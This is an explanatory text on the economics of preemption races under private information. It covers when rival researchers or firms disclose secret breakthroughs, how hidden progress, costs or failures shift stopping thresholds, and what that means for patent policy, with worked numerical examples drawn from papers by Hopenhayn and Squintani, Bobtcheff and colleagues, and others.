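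Both teams start from the same delay because a team that was sure to be first could safely wait a little longer. At year 7.1, when disclosures begin, results from first-day breakthroughs are improving by about 9 percent a year after discounting, so each team must disclose at a rate of 9 percent a year to keep the other indifferent between disclosing and waiting. For the strong team, this is less than half the rate at which it has breakthroughs, so each later breakthrough waits longer to be disclosed. The weak team has to disclose faster than it has breakthroughs, which it can do only by shortening its delays.

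Because the strong team has higher standards, it loses some races in which it was ahead. If it has its breakthrough in year 5, it discloses in year 14.4. A weak team with a breakthrough in year 9 would disclose in about year 13.6 and win. The weak team has the first breakthrough in only 20 percent of races, but it wins about a third of all races.

If the strong team becomes even stronger, the weak team always waits less. Raising the strong team's rate to 0.4 also shortens the strong team's own delay after a first-day breakthrough, from 7.1 years to 6.2, because the weak team has become more hurried. After a late breakthrough, the strong team's delay can get shorter or longer. In the illustration, it gets longer if the strong team's rate was already above the discount rate, as it is here.

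Teams can also differ in how much they gain from waiting. A researcher whose results have more growth potential, or whose employer rewards excellence more steeply, again waits longer than her rival. Because she is less hasty, her rival can also take more time, at least after an early breakthrough. A hiring committee that demands excellent papers from its young researchers may therefore improve their competitors' work too, whereas a laboratory that has more ideas makes its competitors' work worse.

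Within a race, abler teams wait longer than their rivals, but Bobtcheff and colleagues note that this pattern reverses across separate races. In the table, a strong team facing an equal waits 4 years, while a weak team facing an equal waits 10. A quiet field of average researchers could therefore produce more careful work than a crowded field of brilliant ones.

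## Progress that keeps arriving in secret

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, each researcher has a single breakthrough and can then plan when to disclose it. Many projects progress less predictably. A team working on a better battery may make a large gain this month, none for a year, and then two small gains in a week. The team can't plan a date, so after each improvement it has to decide whether its battery is good enough to patent.

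*Preemption Games with Private Information*, by Hopenhayn and Squintani, models this kind of race, and Fudenberg and Koh still cite it in 2026 for the case of privately observed progress. Two firms start from zero at the same time. Each firm's improvements arrive at a constant Poisson rate ρ, and the size w of each improvement is drawn at random from a distribution G. A firm's progress x is the sum of its improvements so far, so it never falls. Staying in the race costs c per unit of time, and both firms discount the future at rate r.

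Either firm can end the race at any moment by claiming priority. A firm that does so with progress x receives u(x). The losing firm receives ℓ(x, y), which may depend on its own progress x and the winner's progress y, and is always less than the u(x) it could have had by claiming first. Both firms know ρ, G and c, but neither sees the other's progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani defend the assumption that ρ, G and c are known by pointing out that research budgets, laboratories and staff are usually public even when results are not.

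For example, suppose the winner's payoff equals its progress, so u(x) = x, and the loser gets nothing. Improvements arrive once a year on average (ρ = 1), and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small gains are common and large ones rare. Research is free (c = 0), and the discount rate is 50 percent a year. The thresholds below depend only on the ratio of the discount rate to ρ. They would be the same with a more realistic discount rate of 5 percent and one improvement every ten years on average, but everything would take ten times as long.

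Hopenhayn and Squintani require payoffs to be bounded above, but in the illustration the payoff equals progress, which has no upper bound. A payoff that flattened out at a level the firms almost never reach would fit the paper's assumptions better and barely change the numbers.

For a firm with no rival, waiting a year brings an expected improvement of 1 but loses half of what the firm could already have collected. The gain and the loss are equal when x = 2, so a lone firm claims priority as soon as its progress reaches 2.

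### What a silent rival might have

A firm with a rival has to estimate how likely the rival is to move soon, which looks intractable. Suppose the rival claims priority when its progress reaches a threshold that has gone up and down over time, and that was 0.9 at the end of year 1 and is 1.2 now, at the end of year 3. If the rival has still not claimed priority, its progress must have been below 0.9 at the first date, below 1.2 at the second, and below the threshold on every day in between. Its progress could be 1.1 now, but only if it made some of that progress after the threshold had risen. To work out the odds, the firm would have to track every path the rival's progress might have taken. The rival's threshold also depends on its beliefs about the firm, which are just as complicated.

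Hopenhayn and Squintani avoid this problem by looking for an equilibrium in which the threshold z(t) falls steadily over time. If a rival's progress is below today's threshold, it was also below the threshold on every earlier date, because its progress was no higher then and the threshold was higher. Knowing that a rival has been silent so far is therefore equivalent to knowing that its progress today is below z(t).

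This is the paper's Lemma 1. Let F(t, y) be the probability that a firm which never stopped would have progress of at most y at date t. Then the probability that a silent rival has progress of at most y is

F(t, y)/F(t, z(t)).

Suppose that in the illustration the threshold is 1 after one year. By then, a firm has a 36.8 percent chance of having had no improvement and a 65.4 percent chance of having progress below 1. So if the rival is silent, the chance that it has had no improvement is 36.8/65.4, or 56 percent.

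Whatever the rival does, a firm does best to claim priority once its progress reaches a threshold. An extra unit of progress is worth its full amount to a firm that claims now but less to one that waits, because later payoffs are discounted and the rival may claim first. More progress therefore makes claiming more attractive relative to waiting. The argument requires that the winner's payoff not grow at an increasing rate as progress rises, and that a firm's progress matter at least as much to it when it wins as when it loses.

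### The value of staying in

Let V(x, t) be the value of being in the race at date t with progress x, when nobody has yet moved. While a firm prefers to wait, the return on this value, rV, must equal what the firm expects to gain or lose per unit of time. There are five parts to this:

- The firm pays the research cost, which contributes −c.
- Time passes, and the value changes even if nothing happens. This contributes V_t(x, t), the rate of change of V with the date.
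- The firm may make an improvement of its own. This contributes ρE[V(x + w, t) − V(x, t)], where E is the average over possible improvements.
- The rival may stop without making any new progress, because the falling threshold has come down to where it already is. This happens at rate −z′(t) f(t, z(t))/F(t, z(t)), where f is the density of F, and the firm then loses V(x, t) − ℓ(x, z(t)).
- The rival, with progress y, may make an improvement that carries it past the threshold. This contributes −ρE[V(x, t) − ℓ(x, y + w); y + w > z(t)]. The average uses the beliefs from Lemma 1 for y and counts only improvements large enough to end the race.

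Together these give

rV(x, t) = −c + V_t(x, t) + ρE[V(x + w, t) − V(x, t)] + [V(x, t) − ℓ(x, z(t))] z′(t) f(t, z(t))/F(t, z(t)) − ρE[V(x, t) − ℓ(x, y + w); y + w > z(t)].

To find the threshold, look at a firm whose progress is exactly z(t). It is indifferent between waiting and stopping, so V equals u(z). The payoff from stopping doesn't depend on the date, so V_t is zero there. Any further improvement would put the firm above the threshold and make it stop at once, so V(z + w, t) equals u(z + w). With these substitutions, V disappears from the equation and only the threshold is left:

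[u(z) − ℓ(z, z)] z′(t) f(t, z)/F(t, z) = ru(z) + c − ρE[u(z + w) − u(z)] + ρE[u(z) − ℓ(z, y + w); y + w > z].

The right-hand side is the net cost of waiting if the rival's threshold stayed fixed. It is the sum of the interest forgone, the research cost and the danger from the rival's next improvement, minus the firm's own expected gain. The left-hand side is negative because the threshold is falling, so a firm at its threshold would still prefer to wait if its rival's threshold were fixed. The extra danger from the rival's falling threshold makes the firm indifferent. This is the same unravelling as before, but it happens gradually over the length of the race.

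The illustration allows a simpler reading. Let h(t) be the rival's hazard rate, from both causes together. A firm at the threshold gains 1 a year by waiting and loses (r + h) times its progress, so

z(t) = 1/(r + h(t)).

This has the same form as the maturation delay 1/(r + λ) in the single-breakthrough race, except that the rival's hazard rate changes with how much progress a silent rival has probably accumulated.

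### From 1.29 towards 0.67

At the very start the rival has nothing, so only a single improvement larger than the whole threshold could make it stop. The starting threshold solves

ru(z) = −c + ρE[u(z + w) − u(z)] − ρE[u(z) − ℓ(z, w); w > z].

In the illustration an improvement exceeds z with probability e^(−z), so this becomes 0.5z = 1 − ze^(−z), and z is about 1.29.

A rival that has stayed silent for a very long time is almost certainly just below the threshold. Any improvement at all would then make it stop. The threshold approaches the solution of

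ru(z) = −c + ρE[u(z + w) − u(z)] − ρE[u(z) − ℓ(z, z + w)],

which in the illustration is 0.5z = 1 − z, or z = 0.67. So the race begins with firms that want about two-thirds of what a lone firm would want, and they end up willing to accept one-third.

Solving the differential equation numerically gives the path between these limits.

| Time since the start | Stopping threshold | Hazard rate of a silent rival | Chance that the race is still on |
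|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.29 | 0.28 per year | 100% |
| 6 months | 1.06 | 0.44 per year | 69% |
| 1 year | 0.99 | 0.51 per year | 42% |
| 2 years | 0.92 | 0.59 per year | 14% |
| 3 years | 0.88 | 0.64 per year | 4% |
| 5 years | 0.83 | 0.70 per year | 0.3% |
| Limit | 0.67 | 1 per year | 0% |

More than half of the threshold's total fall comes within the first year or so, and half of all races end within ten months. The last part of the fall is so slow that the threshold is still 0.83 after five years, when only about three races in a thousand are still running. The lower limit is useful for the mathematics, and Hopenhayn and Squintani rely on it when they compare this race with one in which progress is public and with a team that pools its results. But it is a poor forecast of what firms would patent, because hardly any races last long enough for the threshold to come close to it.

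Firms usually claim priority with more progress than the threshold requires, because an improvement carries them past it. In the illustration, the falling threshold accounts for only about 7 percent of the rival's hazard rate after a year, and improvements account for the rest. The race ends after 13 months on average and the winner's progress averages about 2, whereas a lone firm would take three years and finish with progress of 3.

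### One equilibrium, but perhaps not the only one

Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that an equilibrium with a falling threshold exists (Theorem 1). This requires the two conditions already mentioned, and also that firms with no progress want to stay in the race and firms with enormous progress want to leave it. If the loser's payoff meets two more conditions, which hold trivially when the loser gets nothing, every such equilibrium starts at the first limit and approaches the second.

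Hopenhayn and Squintani prove existence by bounding a solution of the differential equation between a curve and a lower limit. The curve gives, for each date, the level of progress at which waiting would exactly break even if the rival's threshold stood still. It falls over time because a silent rival's likely progress rises. Any solution on or below the curve at some date has been falling up to that date. Hopenhayn and Squintani take solutions that meet the curve at later and later dates, and show that at least one solution stays between the curve and the lower limit forever.

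They do not prove that there is only one falling threshold, and their construction allows for several with the same beginning and end. The illustration seems to have just one, since two solutions of its equation move apart over time and cannot both stay within the limits. But that depends on these particular numbers and does not settle the general case.

A bigger gap is that other kinds of equilibria may exist. If both firms expected the threshold to rise for a while, the shortcut in Lemma 1 would fail, and the paper doesn't establish whether such expectations could be self-fulfilling. Bobtcheff and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique for a single breakthrough, but there is no matching result for progress that keeps arriving. The model therefore shows only that two rational firms could behave in this way.

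### Why silence becomes more frightening

A rival's silence becomes more worrying over time in this race, whereas it eventually became reassuring in the race where players were unsure whether a rival had the idea at all. In the illustration, the chance that a silent rival has made no progress falls from 100 percent at the start to 56 percent after one year, 36 percent after two and 25 percent after three.

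As time passes, a silent rival has had longer to make improvements, which raises its likely progress, but the threshold it has failed to reach also falls, which lowers the ceiling on that progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that for any fixed ceiling, the rival's likely progress rises towards the ceiling over time. They assume that G is log-concave, as exponential and many other common distributions are. In the long run nearly all the probability lies just under the ceiling, so a firm that has seen nothing from its rival for years should expect it to be one small improvement away from patenting.

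The two firms' improvements are independent, so a firm that makes no progress for three years learns nothing about its rival from that. But by then it is willing to patent something it would have thought too modest at the start. The date matters to both firms even though the payoff from a given level of progress never changes.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone knows ρ. Real firms may not know how productive a rival's laboratory is. A long silence would then also suggest that the laboratory is slow or working on something that doesn't pay off, so the fear would grow more slowly and might even shrink.

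It also depends on progress never falling. That assumption is reasonable for technical knowledge, but less so for a project's value. Gorno and Iachan (2019), in *Competitive Real Options under Private Information*, use the example of a race to sell the first autonomous car. A prototype can reveal a flaw, a market study can disappoint, and a supplier or a source of financing can disappear.

In one model, the expected value of each firm's product drifts upwards at an average rate μ, with random fluctuations of volatility σ that only the firm observes. The first firm to release its product takes the market. A rival that has released nothing for decades is more likely to have suffered setbacks than to be close to release. In a simulation with a release cost of 1, a product value that starts at 0 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the hazard rate of a rival's release climbs to almost 2.5 percent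 a year and then falls towards 0.1 percent. The product value at which firms choose to release falls to about 4.8 at first, then recovers over many decades towards 6.75, close to the 6.9 at which a firm with no rival would release.

For a wide range of starting beliefs, Gorno and Iachan show that the rival's hazard rate approaches μ²/(2σ²) if the equilibrium is smooth enough. They leave open whether an equilibrium always exists. The formula suggests that the disagreement with Hopenhayn and Squintani is partly one of degree, because the long-run danger depends on how often projects in the field go backwards. In the simulation, σ is 24 times as large as μ, so good and bad news are almost equally common and the long-run danger is tiny. If μ and σ were both 0.5, the hazard rate would approach 0.5 a year, and a firm would have good reason to stay worried about a quiet rival.

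### When stronger patents slow patenting down

Hopenhayn and Squintani apply their model to patent policy by writing the winner's payoff as

u(x) = αv(x) − c₀.

Here v(x) is the full value of the innovation, α is the share of that value that a patent lets the winner keep, and c₀ is the cost of developing the patented invention into a product. Stronger patents mean a higher α. One might expect them to make rivals patent earlier, since each has more to lose if another patents first.

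Their Proposition 1 shows that this needn't be so. A higher development cost raises the threshold at every date, because firms wait for something worth the expense. A higher research cost lowers it, because waiting is more expensive. The effect of α depends on the relative size of the two costs. Stronger patents lower the threshold, so firms patent sooner, if research is cheap relative to development, but raise it, so firms patent later, if research is relatively expensive. The result can fail if the loser's payoff is large.

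The reason is easiest to see when the loser gets nothing, because doubling α then has the same effect on the threshold as halving the costs of development and research. Cheaper development makes a firm willing to patent a smaller advance, and cheaper research makes it willing to keep researching. If both costs were zero, α would have no effect, just as making every result twice as valuable left the maturation delay unchanged.

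In the illustration, suppose that research costs 0.2 a year and development is free. If stronger patents give the winner all of the innovation's value instead of half, the starting threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.87. If research is free and development costs 0.2, the same reform lowers the threshold from 1.96 to 1.64.

A firm that waits a year pays c for research but saves (r + h)c₀, because it postpones the development cost c₀ and may avoid it altogether if the rival wins. Stronger patents delay patenting when c is larger than this saving. Since the rival's hazard rate h rises during the race, a reform could make firms more patient early on and less patient later. The proposition excludes such mixed cases by considering only costs that are far enough apart.

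In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, the later paper with a single breakthrough, Hopenhayn and Squintani found a corresponding condition. Stronger patents lengthen the wait if they raise the growth of the winner's payoff by more than they raise the interest forgone and the expected loss from being beaten. They cite Lerner's work on 177 changes of patent policy in sixty countries between 1850 and 2000, which found some support for an inverted U, where patent applications rise and then fall as protection gets stronger. This fits the idea that stronger patents can reduce patenting, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a count of applications doesn't show whether firms are waiting for a better invention or have given up on the research.

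The models so far also let a firm reveal its progress only by ending the race. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study firms that can disclose an intermediate breakthrough while the race for the final product continues. They find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage this disclosure too, which keeps useful knowledge from spreading and slows innovation. The reward for winning thus affects both how finished an invention is when it appears and how much rivals can learn from each other before then.

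## Does hiding progress delay the first move?

The secret races discussed so far end later than Fudenberg and Tirole's race, in which rivals see everything, but they also differ from it in other ways. Bobtcheff and Mariotti's players, for example, may not have the idea yet. A fair test keeps the discoveries and payoffs the same and changes only whether each rival can see what the other has. Hopenhayn and Squintani run this test on their race with continuing improvements and conclude that secrecy delays patenting.

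### The argument that it does

Suppose that two firms improve their inventions at random moments, as before, but that each now sees every improvement the other makes.

If firm A is about to claim priority, firm B would rather claim too, since some chance of winning is better than losing for certain. The race therefore always ends with both firms trying to claim at the same moment. This creates many equilibria. If each firm expects the other to claim today, both claim today, even if both would have preferred to wait. Showing that firms wait longer in the secret race than in one of these hasty equilibria would prove little, so Hopenhayn and Squintani compare the secret race with the most patient equilibrium of the visible one.

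Even the most patient visible race has a furthest point, a pair of progress levels at which either firm's next improvement, however small, would end the race. A firm at that point knows its rival could end the race this way, and this danger limits both firms' patience from the first day. In the secret race, a firm faces that much danger only after a very long time, when a silent rival is almost certainly just below its threshold. By then the threshold has fallen close to its lower limit, z∞, which is 0.67 in the earlier illustration.

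The threshold in the secret race is above z∞ at every date, so firms require more progress before moving when they cannot see their rivals' progress than when they can.

In the illustration, suppose that whichever firm has just improved can claim first. At the furthest point, a firm with progress x expects x + 1 if it makes the next improvement, since improvements average 1, and nothing if its rival does. Waiting is therefore worth (x + 1)/2.5, where 2.5 is the sum of the two firms' improvement rates (1 each) and the discount rate (0.5). This is at least x only if x is at most 0.67. If a coin toss decides who wins instead, waiting is worth (x + 0.5)/2.5, and x can be at most 0.33.

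| Race | Progress at which firms claim | Average length | Winner's average progress | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 1.29, falling towards 0.67 | 13 months | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| Visible, latest improver claims first | 0.67 | 10.5 months | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| Visible, coin toss | 0.33 | 8 months | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The coin toss does so much damage because half the time it gives the patent to the firm that didn't make the latest improvement, and that firm usually has almost nothing to patent.

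### What the theorem establishes

Hopenhayn and Squintani's Theorem 2 states the result for more general payoffs. If x_A and x_B are the two firms' progress, then in every equilibrium of the visible race the firms can keep going only while

x_A + x_B ≤ 2z∞.

This bound implies that the visible race is shorter on average than the time until either firm reaches z∞. The secret race lasts longer than that time because its threshold is always above z∞.

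The theorem needs eight conditions. Six are also used to establish the secret race's falling threshold and its two limits. The other two require that the gap between a firm's payoffs from winning and losing depend at least as much on its own progress as on its rival's. These two could fail if a strong patent held by the winner badly harmed the loser's existing business. All the conditions on the loser's payoff hold automatically when the loser gets nothing.

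The step from the bound to the average length has a gap. In the illustration, a pair of firms with progress of 1.2 and 0 satisfies the bound because the sum is below 1.33, yet the firm at 1.2 is already well past 0.67. A race that continued until the sum reached 1.33 would last 14 months on average, longer than the secret race and longer than the 10.5 months it takes for one of the firms to reach 0.67. To make this step, the published proof treats the time until the first of two firms reaches z∞ as equal to the time one particular firm would need. But the faster of two firms usually gets there sooner than a firm picked in advance, which needs 20 months in the illustration instead of 10.5.

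The conclusion still holds if the loser's payoff doesn't depend on the winner's progress. In that case, an earlier step of the same proof caps each firm's progress separately at z∞. A visible race must then end by the time either firm passes z∞, and a secret race can't end before that. So for any given sequence of improvements, the secret race lasts at least as long as the visible one. This covers every winner-take-all race, including the illustration. When the winner's progress does affect the loser's payoff, for instance if the winning patent becomes the industry standard, the conclusion may still hold, but this proof doesn't establish it.

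The comparison also covers only secret equilibria in which the threshold falls steadily. As the previous section explained, the secret race may have others.

### Why the racers may prefer secrecy

Secrecy benefits both firms in the illustration. Each has an expected payoff of 0.63 at the start, about a tenth more than in the better of the two races where progress is visible. The firms still move earlier than would be best for them jointly.

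Hopenhayn and Squintani's Theorem 3 compares competing firms with a team that pools its information, patents the better invention and shares the proceeds. Late in the race, the team would always continue at progress levels where competing firms stop. If the loser's payoff doesn't depend on the winner's progress, this holds throughout the race. Otherwise, the comparison can go either way early in the race. In the illustration, a team would never patent before its better project reached 2, the level at which a lone firm stops, because it could always ignore the weaker project and do as well as the lone firm.

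Both firms want the first move to come later than it does, and secrecy delays it somewhat. Each firm would like to know its rival's progress, but both would be worse off if each could see the other's.

Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest their result may help explain why US patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s. Industrial espionage became easier around then, so firms may have had more reason to fear that rivals knew what they had developed. They also point to patent data in which mechanical and chemical firms hold many patents with few citations, while computer and communications firms hold fewer patents with more citations. They argue that researchers in an old field have a good idea of what other laboratories could achieve, whereas researchers in a new field may be pursuing very different approaches. Both patterns fit the theory but don't test it, because patent law also became more favourable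 to patent holders in the 1980s, and old and new industries differ in much more than how well rivals can guess each other's progress.

### When the secret is a fixed cost

A firm may also know exactly how far its rival has got but not how much the rival would have to pay to move. Lambrecht and Perraudin study this case in *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* (1999), a working paper published as an article in 2003. Each firm can pay a fixed cost k to enter a market, and the first to invest takes the whole market. Everyone can see the income the market would bring, which fluctuates at random. Each firm knows its own cost but only the probability distribution of its rival's.

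With a discount rate r and average income growth μ, investing breaks even when annual income reaches (r − μ)k. A firm with no rival waits for more, because income might fall and it can't undo the investment. It invests at

β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)k,

where β is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on the growth and volatility of income. A firm with a rival whose cost is hidden invests at

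(β + h)/(β + h − 1) × (r − μ)k.

Here h measures the danger from the rival. If income rises by 1 percent to a new high, the chance that the rival invests is about h percent. When h is zero, the trigger is the same as for a firm with no rival. As h grows without limit, the trigger falls to the break-even level, where two firms with equal and known costs would invest. The trigger under secrecy therefore lies between these two levels.

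In one of Lambrecht and Perraudin's examples, a firm with no rival waits until income is 1.56 times the break-even level. With one rival, it invests at 1.30 times that level if the rival's cost could be almost anything, and at 1.04 times if the firms' costs are likely to be very similar. More rivals lower the trigger further, because h is multiplied by their number. With four rivals instead of one, the 1.30 trigger would fall to about 1.13.

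The comparison with break-even assumes equal costs, so it gives only limited support to the claim that secrecy causes delay. Lambrecht and Perraudin note that when costs are known and unequal, the lower-cost firm can wait until just before its rival would break even. If the rival's cost is 50 percent higher, the lower-cost firm can wait until income is almost 1.5 times its own break-even level. With costs hidden, it would have invested at 1.30 times that level because it could not tell that its rival was no threat.

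In the example with widely varying costs, two firms' costs differ by more than 30 percent about two-thirds of the time. In all of those cases, revealing the costs would delay the first investment. The average trigger would rise from 1.30 to 1.40 times break-even. When costs are tightly clustered, the average trigger is almost the same whether costs are hidden or revealed, at about 1.04. In this model, secrecy delays the first move when the rivals are evenly matched and hastens it when they are not.

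*Real Options in an Oligopoly Under Incomplete and Asymmetric Information* (2012) also finds that the value of waiting depends on the quality of a firm's information about its competitor, the size of the first-mover advantage, and the number of competitors.

### What a leader can learn from seeing its rival

A firm's cost never changes in that model, but progress changes over time, so a leader who can see that she is ahead must also worry about how long her lead will last. The single-breakthrough race is a simple way to study this. In the earlier illustration, with a breakthrough rate of 0.2 per year and a discount rate of 5 percent, the winner discloses after 4 years when breakthroughs are secret.

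If both researchers instead see each breakthrough as it happens, the first to have one knows that she is alone and can keep improving her result until her rival also has a breakthrough. Neither can safely wait after that, as in Bobtcheff and colleagues' case of two breakthroughs known to have come on the same day, because the newcomer will disclose as soon as her result is worth anything. The outcome for the leader depends on who gets to disclose first at that moment.

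Suppose first that the newcomer can. Her breakthrough then costs the leader everything, so the leader faces the same 20 percent annual risk as in the secret race. She stops when the yearly growth of her result, 1/m at age m, has fallen to 0.05 + 0.2, which again gives 4 years. But now 4 years is the longest the race can last after the first breakthrough, because the rival may have hers sooner. With an upper limit of M years and a breakthrough rate of λ, the average wait is

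(1 − e^(−λM))/λ.

For M = 4 and λ = 0.2, this is 2.8 years.

If a coin toss decides the winner, the leader loses, on average, only half of what she has when the newcomer breaks through. She stops when 1/m = 0.05 + 0.1, so she is willing to wait up to 6.7 years. The average wait is 3.7 years.

If the leader can always disclose first, she keeps the current value of her result when a rival makes a breakthrough and loses only the chance to improve it further. She can therefore plan to wait 20 years, as she would with no rival, and disclose immediately if a rival makes a breakthrough sooner. The average wait is 4.9 years, longer than when breakthroughs are secret.

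| Race | Longest wait after the first breakthrough | Average wait | Average age of the winning result | Value to the two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | 3.27 |
| Visible, newcomer discloses first | 4 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.47 |
| Visible, coin toss | 6.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.05 |
| Visible, leader discloses first | 20 years | 4.9 years | 4.9 years | 3.21 |

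The last column gives the joint payoff, discounted to the date of the first breakthrough. As long as value is proportional to maturation time, the average waits keep the same order for any discount rate and any breakthrough rate, and the secret race's wait falls between those in the last two rows.

Seeing a rival's progress can make a researcher more or less willing to wait. A leader who sees that her rival has no result is reassured, whereas in the secret race she could never rule out that a silent rival already had one. But once the rival also has a breakthrough, both researchers see it and neither dares to wait. The reassurance is worth more to a leader who knows she will be able to react to that breakthrough in time.

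### Who can react first

In a footnote to their comparison of public and private progress, Hopenhayn and Squintani allow two rules. Either the firm that has just improved claims first, or both firms claim together and each is equally likely to win. Their theorem covers both rules. They do not consider the rule under which an established leader can react before the newcomer, the one that makes the visible race slower in the single-breakthrough example.

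Giving the newcomer the advantage makes sense if firms can claim instantly, because a firm learns of its own improvement slightly before anyone else does and will use even a very short lead. But claims are seldom instant. For example, a laboratory that has had a draft manuscript for two years might hear at a conference that another group has just obtained the same result. The laboratory can submit within days, while the other group still has to make figures and run controls.

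A minimum standard for claims also helps the leader. The newcomer in the example can win with a result that is worth almost nothing, and 55 percent of races in the second row of the table end that way. If a journal or patent office would reject such a claim, the newcomer has to work on her result for longer, which gives the leader time to disclose. Raising the standard could therefore make visibility slow a race that it would otherwise speed up.

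Darwin learned of Wallace's breakthrough before the public did and had time to react, but he didn't win outright. Bobtcheff and colleagues note that Darwin's and Wallace's papers were read together at the Linnean Society in July 1858. Alexander Graham Bell had less time. He knew competitors were working on a telephone and applying for patents. Hopenhayn and Squintani recount in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* that he hurried to the patent office before he had finished his invention. Elisha Gray filed a notice the same day.

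When the race doesn't end with the first move, rivals can still respond after seeing each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that can advance at full speed, or at a slower pace g that keeps them along a safety threshold. Each company holds back partly because its rival would start racing if it saw the company speed up. If the rival sees progress only after a delay L, a company that speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If g is half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress, and the company keeps it even if the rival then starts to race. A longer delay makes the slower pace harder to sustain, so companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

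In that model, secrecy speeds up the race. The result differs from Hopenhayn and Squintani's because a company in that model can still respond after its rival has moved. In a preemption game, the first claim takes the prize and ends the race, so the threat of a later response does not deter anyone.

Secrecy is therefore most likely to delay the first move when the first claim is final, the competitors are closely matched, and a firm with a new result can make its claim before anyone reacts. It is less likely to do so when openness would show that one firm is far ahead and able to defend its lead, or when restraint depends on detecting firms that abandon it.

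### A later date or a better result

The average wait in the single-breakthrough race measures how long the first researcher's rival and the public wait for a disclosure. In the secret race, it also measures how good the disclosed result is, because the researcher with the first breakthrough always wins. But with visible breakthroughs and a coin toss, the race ends only about four months sooner on average, while the winning result has matured for 1.3 years less, because the winner is often a newcomer whose result hasn't matured at all.

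For the researchers themselves, secrecy gives the highest payoff of the four races in the table. The payoff is slightly higher than in the visible race that a leader can always win, although the average wait in that race is longer. Waits there range from a few weeks to 20 years. The very short ones produce results of little value, and the very long ones delay the reward too much to make up for it.

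Whether anyone else gains from delay depends on why waiting makes the move more valuable. In the market with room for one firm, profit grows because the market grows, but the product doesn't improve, so customers gain nothing from a later entry. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy in market entry and technology adoption is good for the firms and likely to be bad for consumers.

When waiting improves the result, the public may benefit from a longer delay. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, Hopenhayn and Squintani show that the best delay for society ends when the yearly growth in a result's social value just covers the interest on that value and the research costs of all the competitors. Rivals keep paying for research while the race goes on, but a firm deciding when to patent ignores what the others spend. Much of this spending may be wasted. They cite a 1998 estimate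 that 30 percent of research spending in Europe and the United States duplicated work that was already patented.

To apply this rule to the secret race, suppose a result's value grows by one unit a year, both to society and to its owner, and each researcher's work costs 0.1 units a year. The researchers would disclose after 3.6 years, but society would do best if they waited 16. Hiding breakthroughs would therefore also benefit the public if the alternative were a visible race that newcomers could win.

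That calculation assumes that only the owner can improve the result. If others could build on it, every year of secrecy would also delay their work. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) presents a model in which disclosure can speed up improvement in the best available solution. Competitors who can't see that solution must either refine their own, which are usually worse, or attempt a large leap past it. The paper tests this prediction partly by comparing open and non-disclosure phases within the same competitions. In a field where many groups can improve on a published result, publishing a rough early version may therefore lead to a better one sooner than its discoverer could have produced it alone.

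## When failures are hidden

In the races discussed so far, a competitor could learn nothing about the worth of its own project from its rival's progress. It can when rivals pursue the same project and none of them knows whether it works. A firm that finds a dangerous side effect and quietly drops its drug, as in the earlier example, has information its rivals would want.

### A project that may not work

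In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that the project is good for every firm with probability p0 and bad for every firm otherwise. Investing costs I and is irreversible. The first firm to invest earns 1 if the project is good, and firms earn nothing in all other cases. Because I is larger than p0, a firm that invested at the start would lose money on average.

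While they wait, the firms test the project at no cost. Only a bad project can fail a test, and each firm finds failures in a bad project at rate λ, independently of the other firms. A firm that finds a failure knows the project is bad and gives up. With probability x, everyone learns of the failure immediately, and otherwise it stays secret forever. Everyone can see when a firm invests.

The paper's numerical example has two firms, with p0 = 0.5, I = 0.7 and λ = 0.8. If time is measured in years, a firm testing a bad project has a 55 percent chance of finding a failure in the first year. To break even, a firm must be at least 70 percent sure the project is good when it invests.

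### Why winning is bad news

Suppose only a fifth of failures become public (x = 0.2), and both firms plan to invest at year 0.92 if they have seen no failure by then. Out of 100 projects, 50 are good. Among the 50 bad ones, a given firm has found no failure of its own in about 24. In about 10 of those 24, its rival has found a failure and kept it secret. In about 11, the rival has found no failure either. In the rest, the rival's failure is public and the firm has given up.

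A firm that has seen no failure could therefore be facing any of 50 good projects or 21 bad ones, so it is 70 percent sure that its project is good. But it is more likely to win the race when the project is bad. When the project is good, both firms try to invest and a coin toss decides, so the firm wins 25 times. When the project is bad, it wins all 10 of the races from which its rival has secretly dropped out, and half of the other 11. Only 25 of the roughly 41 projects it wins are good, or 61 percent, and it loses money on average.

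This is the winner's curse. A firm is more likely to win when its rival has found out that the prize is worthless.

The winner's curse also rules out any equilibrium in which firms choose fixed dates. If both planned to invest on the same date and expected at least to break even, either could do better by investing slightly earlier. It would then win every race instead of losing half the ties, and winning would no longer be bad news. If one firm planned to invest before the other and expected a profit, its rival would invest just before it. If the earlier firm expected only to break even, it would gain by waiting a little longer for more evidence.

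When every failure is public (x = 1), a firm still in the race knows that its rival isn't hiding one, and winning a coin toss is pure luck. Both firms can then plan to invest at year 0.53, when two records without a failure make them 70 percent sure. Investing earlier would lose money, and planning to invest later would give the rival a reason to move first.

### How secrecy delays investment

When some failures stay hidden, the firms randomize. No firm invests before the date t at which

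p0 / [p0 + (1 − p0) e^(−λt) (1 − x + x e^(−λt))] = I.

The left-hand side is a firm's confidence if it has found no failure and its rival has announced none. The factor e^(−λt) is the chance that the firm's own tests of a bad project have found nothing, and the bracket after it is the chance that its rival has announced nothing. In the example, investment can begin at year 0.92 if x is 0.2 and at year 0.60 if x is 0.8.

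After that date, a firm's confidence stays at exactly 70 percent. Its own clean tests make it more confident as time passes, but its rival's failure to invest makes it less confident, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel. For this to happen, a rival that has seen no failure must invest at the rate

λ + (1 + x) λ e^(−2λt)/(k − e^(−2λt)), where k = p0(1 − I)/[(1 − p0)I].

When x is 0.2, this rate starts at 1.9 per year and falls towards 0.8. When x is 0.8, it starts at 12.4 per year. When most failures are public, a quiet rival probably hasn't found a failure, so its silence is worrying only if it would otherwise have been very likely to invest.

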